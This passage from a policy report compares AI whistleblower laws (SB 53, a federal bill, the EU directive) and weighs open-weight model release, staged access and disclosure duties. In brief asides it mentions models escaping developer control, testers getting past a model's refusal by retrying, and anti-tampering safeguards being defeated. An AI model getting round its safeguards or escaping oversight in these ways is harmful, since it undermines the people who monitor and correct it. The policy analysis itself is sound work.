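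The threshold for those reports is high. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

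These conditions exclude some very serious harms. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. A flaw that would kill hundreds of people one at a time might not count either. Employees can seldom calculate whether a new kind of risk threatens 49 lives or 51, and those unsure whether they are protected may well stay silent.

SB 53 does even less about concentration of power. None of the three kinds of harm covers executives or officials using AI to gain control over other people, and the definition excludes lawful federal government activity. An employee who objected to helping officials monitor their political opponents would have to show that the plan broke a law.

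Other laws set a simpler threshold. Illinois protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths, and New York's protection can apply to a danger to one person. The UK's general law also protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. A consultation reported in November 2026 may lead to changes in the UK law.

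The federal bill comes close to this approach. It covers failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, which would help if the main threat is misuse by outsiders.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" because, they argue, whistleblowers would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any action it had taken. The words have some use, since they exclude reports about dangers that the company is already handling properly. Whistleblowers also need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which lightens the burden. But employees cannot always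 see what their managers are doing about a problem, and deleting the words would protect those who know about the danger but not about the response.

The federal bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, although the states have passed most of the rules written for frontier developers. An employee who told a federal official that a company was breaking SB 53 might therefore have no federal protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and to protect reports made to state regulators and attorneys general.

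The EU directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. It does not protect reports of dangers that involve no breach. This gap matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers could also be breaches.

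### What they have to believe

All three texts protect people who turn out to be wrong, if they had good grounds for their belief. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", the federal bill a reasonable belief, and the EU directive reasonable grounds to think the information was true at the time. Each test depends on what a sensible person with the same information would have thought.

Illinois requires only that people report in good faith, meaning honestly. This reassures employees who have seen one part of a problem and cannot check the rest. It also protects people whose honest fears are unfounded, and somebody has to investigate their reports. A reasonable-belief test seems the better compromise for a no-regret law, because mistaken reports are one of the main drawbacks if AI causes only ordinary harms.

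Legislators should at least apply the same test to using a reporting channel and to protection from retaliation. SB 53 lets employees use a company's internal reporting channel if they act in good faith, but forbids retaliation against them only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee acting in good faith could use the channel correctly, lose anonymity through the company's mistake, and then have no claim under SB 53 when managers retaliate.

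### Whom they may tell

Reporting inside the company is usually the quickest way to fix a problem, and it keeps secrets safe. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month, and inform directors and senior officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If such a channel had worked well at OpenAI, the warning about poor monitoring might have reached the board as well as the executives who rejected it.

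SB 53 names the state attorney general and federal authorities as recipients for reports made outside the company. The attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and does not have to release them under California's public records law. The federal bill adds any member or committee of Congress, which is an important advantage if power becomes concentrated.

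A law can name a recipient for reports without giving that recipient the staff or powers to act. The federal bill refers to the "appropriate regulatory official" but creates no office to receive reports about AI. The Institute for Law & AI says California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore follow the rules and still send a warning to someone who cannot act on it.

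Bullock and Arnold recommend a designated hotline or office with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports. Companies would know that trained staff were handling their secrets, whistleblowers would know where to go, and the government would learn how to respond before an emergency. The EU's AI Office already has a reporting channel dedicated to AI, California's attorney general runs a general whistleblower hotline, and New York's attorney general opened a reporting portal in September 2026.

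A portal does not itself protect the people who use it. New York's general whistleblower law offers more protection than California's because it also covers contractors and reports of dangers that involve no breach of the law. There is little evidence yet on how much people use these channels. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the SB 53 reports the office has reviewed. If it includes the number of reports and their outcomes, legislators will have some of the evidence they need to judge whether the law is worth its costs.

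The public is the most disputed recipient of whistleblowers' reports. SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect people who go to the press. The EU directive protects them if officials have failed to act on an earlier report, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to officials would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill, but would not protect people who reveal classified information.

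A legislator who adopted these conditions could reduce the risk of dangerous leaks by requiring whistleblowers to leave out technical instructions that are not needed to explain the danger.

### Who has to prove what

If an employee had to prove they were dismissed only because they made a report, almost any record of late arrivals could defeat the claim.

SB 53 and the federal bill divide the burden of proof between the employee and the company. The employee has to show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision to act against them. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Suppose a manager was already considering dismissing a tester for missed deadlines, and dismissed them a week after they reported a danger. The tester could win unless the company had strong evidence that it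 would have dismissed them for the missed deadlines alone.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company proved otherwise. California adopted a similar presumption in a separate law, SB 497. Under the EU directive, which has no 90-day limit, the employer has to justify its action once a person shows that they made a report and suffered harm.

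A presumption of retaliation helps employees most when the company holds the evidence. It also gives employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to file a report first. This drawback is probably acceptable, because companies with good records could still defend themselves and false reports would not qualify for protection. It would be harder to accept in a law that protected every report made in good faith.

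### Remedies and rewards

The U.S. Senate bill offers reinstatement, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. SB 53 mentions only court orders and legal fees, although it preserves remedies under other state laws. Lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers could also claim damages. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, SB 53 lacks compensatory and punitive damages and sets no time limit for claims, while the Institute for Law & AI expects that whistleblowers could claim damages. A legislature can prevent this disagreement by listing the remedies in the law.

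Equity complicates back pay at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. That leaves about $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for a year would be $480,000 to $624,000, which is close to the engineer's total pay for that year. If it also counted equity, the award would be about $1.1 million.

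So doubling back pay roughly replaces a year's missing equity, but leaves little to penalise the company. It also doesn't replace older shares that the company cancels, or any rise in their value. The federal bill would probably let whistleblowers recover shares they had already earned, but courts disagree about shares still due to them. Adding the word "equity" to the definition of back pay, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would settle much of this and cost little to anyone except a company that had retaliated.

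The speed of a remedy may matter as much as its amount. Under SB 53, a court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The federal bill borrows its procedure from the aviation law under which John Barnett complained about Boeing. That procedure allows temporary reinstatement once investigators find reasonable cause, but his case showed that an investigation can last for years. The bill reduces this problem by letting whistleblowers go to federal court, with a jury, if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days.

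However, borrowing the aviation law's procedure seems to leave whistleblowers little time to act. The bill appears to allow six years to sue, but a whistleblower must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation law's limit for that complaint is 90 days. An employee who took four months to find a lawyer might already be too late. Congress could avoid this by giving the complaint its own, longer deadline.

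Many foreign employees hold visas that depend on their employer, so they may fear losing the right to stay in the country more than losing their salary. Gitau and colleagues propose letting those who show credible evidence of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their case continues. This would protect them from a loss that no later payment can fully make up for, but it needs the cooperation of immigration officials.

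Besides compensating the employee, a law can fine the company to change its behaviour. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a negligible sum for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose prison sentences of up to one year for managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a serious danger. Since most reports under the bill would concern serious dangers or security lapses, the longer maximum would often apply. Such penalties would deter retaliation, but they could also make managers afraid to dismiss a careless employee, and would probably reduce support for the bill.

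None of the three texts provides for whistleblower rewards. Rewards would suit reports of fraud better than reports of danger, and a legislature that wants to encourage AI whistleblowers would probably do better to pay for legal advice before they report, when they are still unsure whether the law protects them.

### Contracts that keep people silent

A company can defeat a whistleblower law by getting employees to sign away their rights. Employees cannot waive their rights under the federal bill, even by agreeing to settle disputes in private arbitration. The EU directive also forbids waivers.

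But employees may obey an unenforceable contract because they do not know it is unenforceable, or cannot afford to find out. A stronger option is to prohibit the contract itself. SB 53 bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and requires developers to tell these employees about their rights. Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in the federal bill, modelled on a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission already enforces against companies whose contracts discourage reports to it.

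Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have fully solved Daniel Kokotajlo's problem at OpenAI. Both protect reports to managers and officials, so a company could still ask departing employees not to criticise it in public, as long as the contract allowed protected reports. A legislature that wants to stop companies from making employees' earned shares depend on their silence has to prohibit that directly.

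### One contractor under three regimes

Suppose a freelance tester works for a frontier developer with revenue over $500 million. The developer's published framework promises that every new model will have a monitor to detect customers seeking help with biological weapons. The tester finds that the company has released a model without the monitor. She tells her manager and then an official, and the company ends her contract. No federal statute clearly forbids a company from breaking such a promise.

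California does forbid it, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who reported the missing monitor to the attorney general or a manager would be protected, but the tester is not, because she is a contractor. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. If she could not, she might lose her income for making a report that led the state to punish the company.

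She should at least have immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act for what she told the official in confidence, because SB 53 makes the missing monitor illegal. That immunity would not restore her contract. If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, SB 53's duty to follow a framework would not apply, so she might lose the immunity.

The federal bill, if Congress passed it, would cover her as an independent contractor. Breaking SB 53 is not a breach of federal law, so she would have to rely on the bill's words about failing to respond appropriately to a danger. Those words could help her because the company did not carry out what its own framework described as an appropriate response to the risk of biological weapons. The company might reply that another safeguard does the same job, but her belief could still be reasonable if nobody had told her about it. If the missing safeguard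 were minor, such as a late internal review, she would probably have no claim.

She could tell her manager, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress, but not a journalist. To seek a remedy, she could complain to the Labor Department, then sue if the department took more than 180 days. Reinstatement and back pay suit employees better than freelancers, so much of her award might have to come from compensation for other losses. The FRONTIER Act could make her case easier if it required companies to follow the risk plans they must write under it, because the missing monitor would then breach federal law.

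In an EU country, the directive would cover her as a self-employed person. If the model is powerful enough for the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, she could reasonably believe that releasing it without the monitor breached the duty to reduce such risks, although breaking a published framework does not automatically breach the act. She could tell the company, the national authority or the AI Office, and could go public if they failed to act or if the danger was imminent. The directive counts ending a contract for services early as retaliation, and the company would have to justify doing so. How much she could recover would depend on national law.

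If she instead works for an outside testing firm, the EU directive still covers her. The federal bill would bar her firm from punishing her, but would not stop the developer from demanding her removal from the project. SB 53 would not protect her against the developer either. The amendment for outside evaluators would close this gap in the federal bill, which makes it one of the most useful changes on the list.

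### A checklist for a draft

A legislator can test a draft with the following questions.

1. Does it protect contractors and outside evaluators against the developer, as well as against their own employer?
2. Can they report a serious danger that breaks no law, without having to calculate the number of deaths?
3. Does it protect a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, and use the same test for internal and external reports?
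4. Can they choose between recipients, at least one of which is independent of the executive branch?
5. Does the main recipient have the staff to understand a report, the power to act on it and a secure way to store it?
6. Does the company have to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report?
7. Do the remedies mention equity and visas, and can a whistleblower get help before the case ends?
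8. Is every deadline long enough for someone who has just lost a job to find a lawyer?
9. Does it prohibit contracts that discourage protected reports, as well as making them unenforceable?
10. Will officials publish how many reports they receive, how many prove well founded and what the investigations cost?

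## Whether to encourage, stage or forbid open release of model weights

A government that bans the publication of model weights can lift the ban later, whereas published weights cannot be recalled. But while the ban lasts, everyone else has to rely on the few companies that keep powerful models on their own servers.

### What publication changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models. According to its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer supervise the model, recall it, or strengthen its safeguards when people find a way round them.

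Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few times.

The benefits of open release, like the risks, come from people having the weights. They can run the model on their own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a specialised task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

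Open models are also cheap, which helps attackers as much as everyone else. Any company with servers can offer one to its customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

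In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the open model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An investigator's request for help with malicious code looks much like a criminal's, so safeguards strict enough to stop criminals will sometimes block investigators too.

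### How the balance changes between scenarios

If misuse is the main danger, releasing a highly capable model probably does more harm than good, because criminals gain a tool that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream have already found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Computer security is a partial exception, because defenders can use the same tools. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware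 gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders gain even less in biology, where nobody can send out a security update.

Loss of control also counts against releasing the most capable models, because nobody can shut down every copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how a developer shut down two closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Being able to do this would be very valuable if a model began to act against its developer's wishes. But outsiders who can study a model's weights may find problems that its developer missed. For weaker models this benefit could well exceed the risk, while for the most dangerous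 ones a developer could give researchers access without publishing the weights.

The same episode looks alarming to someone who fears concentration of power. As a contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog puts it, the US government effectively withdrew a technology from the whole world through a secret letter. A government could try the same thing to cripple its opponents, but it could not disable a model they already had on their own computers.

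Open release only partly protects against this danger. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give their weights away to sell everything around them, which leaves customers dependent in a different way. Owning a copy of today's model also doesn't enable anyone to train its successor. And a faction planning repression can use an open model without relying on a developer who might refuse to serve it. On balance, open release probably helps in this scenario because it leaves more people with an alternative.

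Open release also helps if AI is an ordinary technology. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's open Qwen model in its customer service. One drawback is that a developer cannot repair every copy when someone finds a flaw. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese open models much easier to trick than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. But these are product defects, and businesses can test for them and choose another supplier.

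Open release of a frontier model is therefore probably harmful in two scenarios and helpful in the other two. The invented scores in the earlier example reflect this pattern. But releasing a model no better than those already in circulation adds little danger in any scenario.

### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful models. They think such policies are nearly impossible to enforce because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Regulators would have to watch more and more developers, and criminals would ignore the rules.

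Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions make society more fragile. If a few companies supply the models that everybody builds on, one flaw can affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping models away from attackers also has little to fall back on when a model leaks. They would prefer to put defences where attacks arrive. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

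The point about enforcement is much stronger for old capabilities than for new ones. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and a government that wants to delay publication by a few months needs to watch only those within its jurisdiction, though foreign developers are the main difficulty.

The argument about fragility applies to open models too. If most developers build on the same free model, a flaw in it will spread just as widely as a flaw in a closed one. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese developers the global default for open models, so this is a realistic concern. Open release makes a variety of models possible but doesn't guarantee that people will use a variety.

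Defences also take time to build, and a temporary restriction might provide that time. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that governments often waste such time and that temporary powers tend to become permanent. A rule on open release therefore needs an end date and a plan for how to use the time until then.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

People who would restrict the release of the most capable models mainly point out that publication is irreversible. A developer who waits and finds the model harmless can still publish it, and has lost only some time.

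An example with invented numbers shows when this argument justifies waiting. Suppose publishing a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Waiting three months loses 3 units of benefit. If tests during the wait would certainly reveal any danger, waiting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 3 per cent. If the tests would catch only half of all dangerous models, the threshold is 6 per cent. If nobody runs tests or prepares defences, waiting achieves nothing.

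Irreversibility is a good reason to delay publication while people are learning something, but a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, which also gives up the benefits of every harmless model.

The example also assumes that nobody else will publish anything similar. Suppose that the 100 units of harm would build up at 5 units a month, and that a foreign developer will publish a comparable model after four months. Holding back the domestic model then avoids only 20 units of harm, and even with perfect tests the threshold rises from 3 to 15 per cent.

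### Marginal risk

This comparison with what would happen anyway is the basis of the marginal-risk approach, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out. It asks analysts to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist, and only then estimate how much risk open models add. Analysts should also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and his colleagues found that most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had not done enough of this to show how much risk open models added.

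The US government took a similar approach in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the publication of weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if models crossed them.

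The evidence on computer security has changed quickly since then. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average. The article treats this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

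That reassurance lasted only until August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In the company's own tests, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. In October the research organisation Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Skilled people could already do this, and it is easier than finding an unknown flaw because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. The marginal risk lies in how much cheaper such attacks have become and how many more people can now attempt them.

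If every developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten successive models that are each 5 per cent riskier than the last would together raise the risk by 63 per cent. Officials can guard against this by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date.

### How far open models lag behind

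How much a restriction achieves depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equivalent model. The table shows how many months earlier closed models had reached the same level as open models, using tests from Epoch AI and AISI. Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and simulated computer networks on which an attack takes many steps. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

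| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
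| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the long attacks than a closed model seven months older that was not among the best even then. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI found a longer lag in October, but it used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened.

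These figures are rough. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models in Epoch AI's May analysis, scored 151.6 on the general index, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. That range is wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

The lag could also change suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps. It also warns against applying its findings to other abilities, so we cannot use them to estimate how soon open models might match closed ones in biology.

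### What a national restriction would achieve

Suppose a company finishes a closed model today and would publish its weights in t months, while a foreign developer will publish the weights of a comparable model in L months. A national ban on open release would delay the open release of a model that capable by L − t months, or not at all if t is at least L.

| When the company would publish | Delay from a ban if L is 4 months | Delay from a ban if L is 7 months |
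|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 months | 7 months |
| After 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| After 6 months | None | 1 month |

An American ban would probably do nothing to reduce hacking at present, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open model most capable of hacking when it came out, though much less capable than the strongest closed American models. A ban would matter only if an American company decided to publish a model close to the frontier.

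Even then, a permanent ban would delay the danger no longer than a waiting period equal to the lag. After that, anyone can get the foreign model, and the ban only stops domestic developers from competing with it.

This calculation treats the lag as fixed, but policy can change it. Publishing an American model might shorten it by giving foreign developers something to build on. They may also catch up through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling two American models. Nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the suspicion is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, which a ban on open release would not do.

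A government could instead try to keep foreign weights out or stop domestic ones from leaving, but experience is discouraging. The Biden administration's export rule for model weights excluded open models, according to a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk. A second essay there says that export controls may buy time but probably cannot succeed where developers everywhere share and adapt open models.

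American officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not restricted it, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Banks and hospitals would obey a ban on using foreign weights but criminals would not, so the country would lose most of the benefits of these models without removing most of the danger.

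Four to seven months is still useful if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime. They can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, and deliver the updates before attackers have an equivalent tool. Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that delivering fixes matters as much as making them, since attackers can learn from a fix that users have not yet received. A browser maker could probably speed up its updates within four months, but a hospital with old equipment might not be able to replace it within seven. In biology, the same period might be enough to tighten checks on people who order dangerous materials, but not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

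### Rules between encouragement and a ban

The mildest intermediate rule is to require tests before release. Users can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for harmful purposes, so testers need to find out what it can do after such changes. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It found that these versions remained less capable than o3, one of its closed models, and added little to what existing open models could do.

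This is the right comparison for marginal risk, but it has limits. A company that wants to release its weights has a reason to be satisfied with its own test results, and no tester can try techniques that nobody has invented yet. Tests are still useful because a model's abilities can surprise its developers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained its model to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

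A stricter rule would also require limited access before open release. Z.ai did this voluntarily with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled conditions. This allows defenders time to prepare and lets more people look for problems while the developer can still correct them. But the company or government that chooses the partners could favour its friends.

The law could then set a minimum waiting period. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Two weeks may be enough for basic tests, but not for most organisations to repair their systems. A longer period would help more, up to about the length of the lag.

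Finally, the law could set conditions for publication, such as requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons made it much harder to teach a model this knowledge later, with little loss of other abilities. The model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because the necessary skills overlap with ordinary programming.

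Another possible condition is a safeguard that resists modification. Researchers have proposed several, but Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined some of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and defeated them with small changes to the method of attack. A law should not treat such a safeguard as sufficient until independent testers have tried and failed to remove it. AISI takes a similar view of the whole field, saying that no current approach guarantees safety but that several in combination could reduce the risk considerably.

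Leading American companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to those that commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would encourage open release while still requiring tests. But it would also let the largest companies cooperate more closely, which is a serious drawback if the danger is concentration of power.

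### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

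This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, although a developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security, whether or not they publish the weights. The act does not forbid publication, but its preamble says compliance may be harder once an open model is released.

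The threshold misses some important models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, so both fall below the limit. Unless the Commission designates such models individually, their developers can use the exemption even if the models are only months behind the frontier. A threshold based on tested abilities would be harder to administer but would match the danger more closely.

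Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells US officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". People in the United States often describe the order as a 30-day review of new models, but it is narrower than that.

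So the 30 days come before limited access, not necessarily before public release. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House withdrew that draft after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models.

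The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework reportedly does. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would exempt open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its terms. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, adds that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might face it later if their abilities improve sharply.

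The framework therefore covers models that a company can still withdraw but excludes open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The exclusion makes some sense while American open models are well behind the frontier, because reviewing closed models gives officials early notice of what open ones may soon be able to do. It would make no sense if an open model were the first to reach a dangerous ability.

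Even this voluntary arrangement is disputed. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten, who calls the 30 days a "reasonable compromise", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thinks the order prepares the way for a licensing system and objects to its classified details. Ball's concern is justified if the danger is concentration of power, because a company cannot easily challenge a decision based on a test it is not allowed to see.

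### Which rule holds up

Neither a general ban on open release nor general encouragement of it holds up across all the risks. A ban delays misuse by a few months at most, and it leaves people worse off if the danger is concentration of power or if AI is an ordinary technology. Encouraging every release is reckless if a model is the first to give the public a seriously dangerous ability.

Encouraging open release is much easier to defend for models that add nothing dangerous to what people can already download. Such a model gives criminals little, while researchers, small companies and anyone worried about dependence on a few suppliers gain another option. If the public cost is small, encouraging its release is probably a no-regret policy. The comparison with models already available has to cover each dangerous ability separately, because a model that is mediocre overall might still be unusually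 good at biology.

A duty to run worst-case tests before releasing model weights is also close to a no-regret policy. The tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they inform officials and the public without giving anyone the power to block a release. Published results should describe the level of danger without explaining how to reproduce it. The duty should apply only to models that might exceed the best open ones, so that it does not burden small developers. A public body could also fund and run the tests, to address the worry that only large companies can afford them.

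Tests alone will not stop a developer who ignores the results. If a model exceeds existing open ones in a dangerous ability, the law could require its developer to give defenders limited access, then wait before releasing the weights. This helps against misuse and probably against loss of control, as long as the tests detect the problem. If AI is an ordinary technology, the drawback is a few months' delay for a small number of models.

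This staged rule is most likely to fail if power becomes concentrated, because a government could use the delay to hold back models that its rivals want. Legislators can limit that risk with a fixed deadline, published criteria, testers independent of both the government and the leading companies, and a right to go to court. Publication should be automatic at the deadline unless officials persuade the court that the model poses a specific and grave danger. Officials should be able to seek an extension for a model that might escape control, even if a similar foreign model is already available, because that would not make the danger acceptable. With these limits the staged rule is robust, but the evidence that courts and testers would be reliable is too weak to call it no-regret.

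The length of the waiting period should depend on the measured lag between closed and open models. If open models fell years behind, or Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, a longer delay would protect people for longer but also prolong their dependence on closed models. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, a waiting period would achieve almost nothing, and governments would do better to spend the money on defences.

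## Disclosure, incident reporting and independent audits

Officials need to know what a model can do to decide how long its developer should wait before publishing the weights, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Information duties require developers to share this evidence with the public, officials or an outside examiner.

Disclosure, incident reporting and independent audits are the main example of the evidence-generating policy that the California group recommended, because legislators can impose them without first deciding which danger is real. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, adds a more urgent reason: governments need to hear about critical incidents early enough to intervene before they become catastrophes.

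### What evidence is worth to people who disagree

An example with invented numbers shows why legislators with different forecasts might want the same reports. Suppose a strict safety rule costs 10 units and prevents 40 units of harm if a danger is real, but prevents nothing if it isn't. A legislator who puts the probability of the danger at 20 per cent expects a net benefit of 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 and votes against the rule. Another who puts it at 50 per cent expects 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 and votes in favour.

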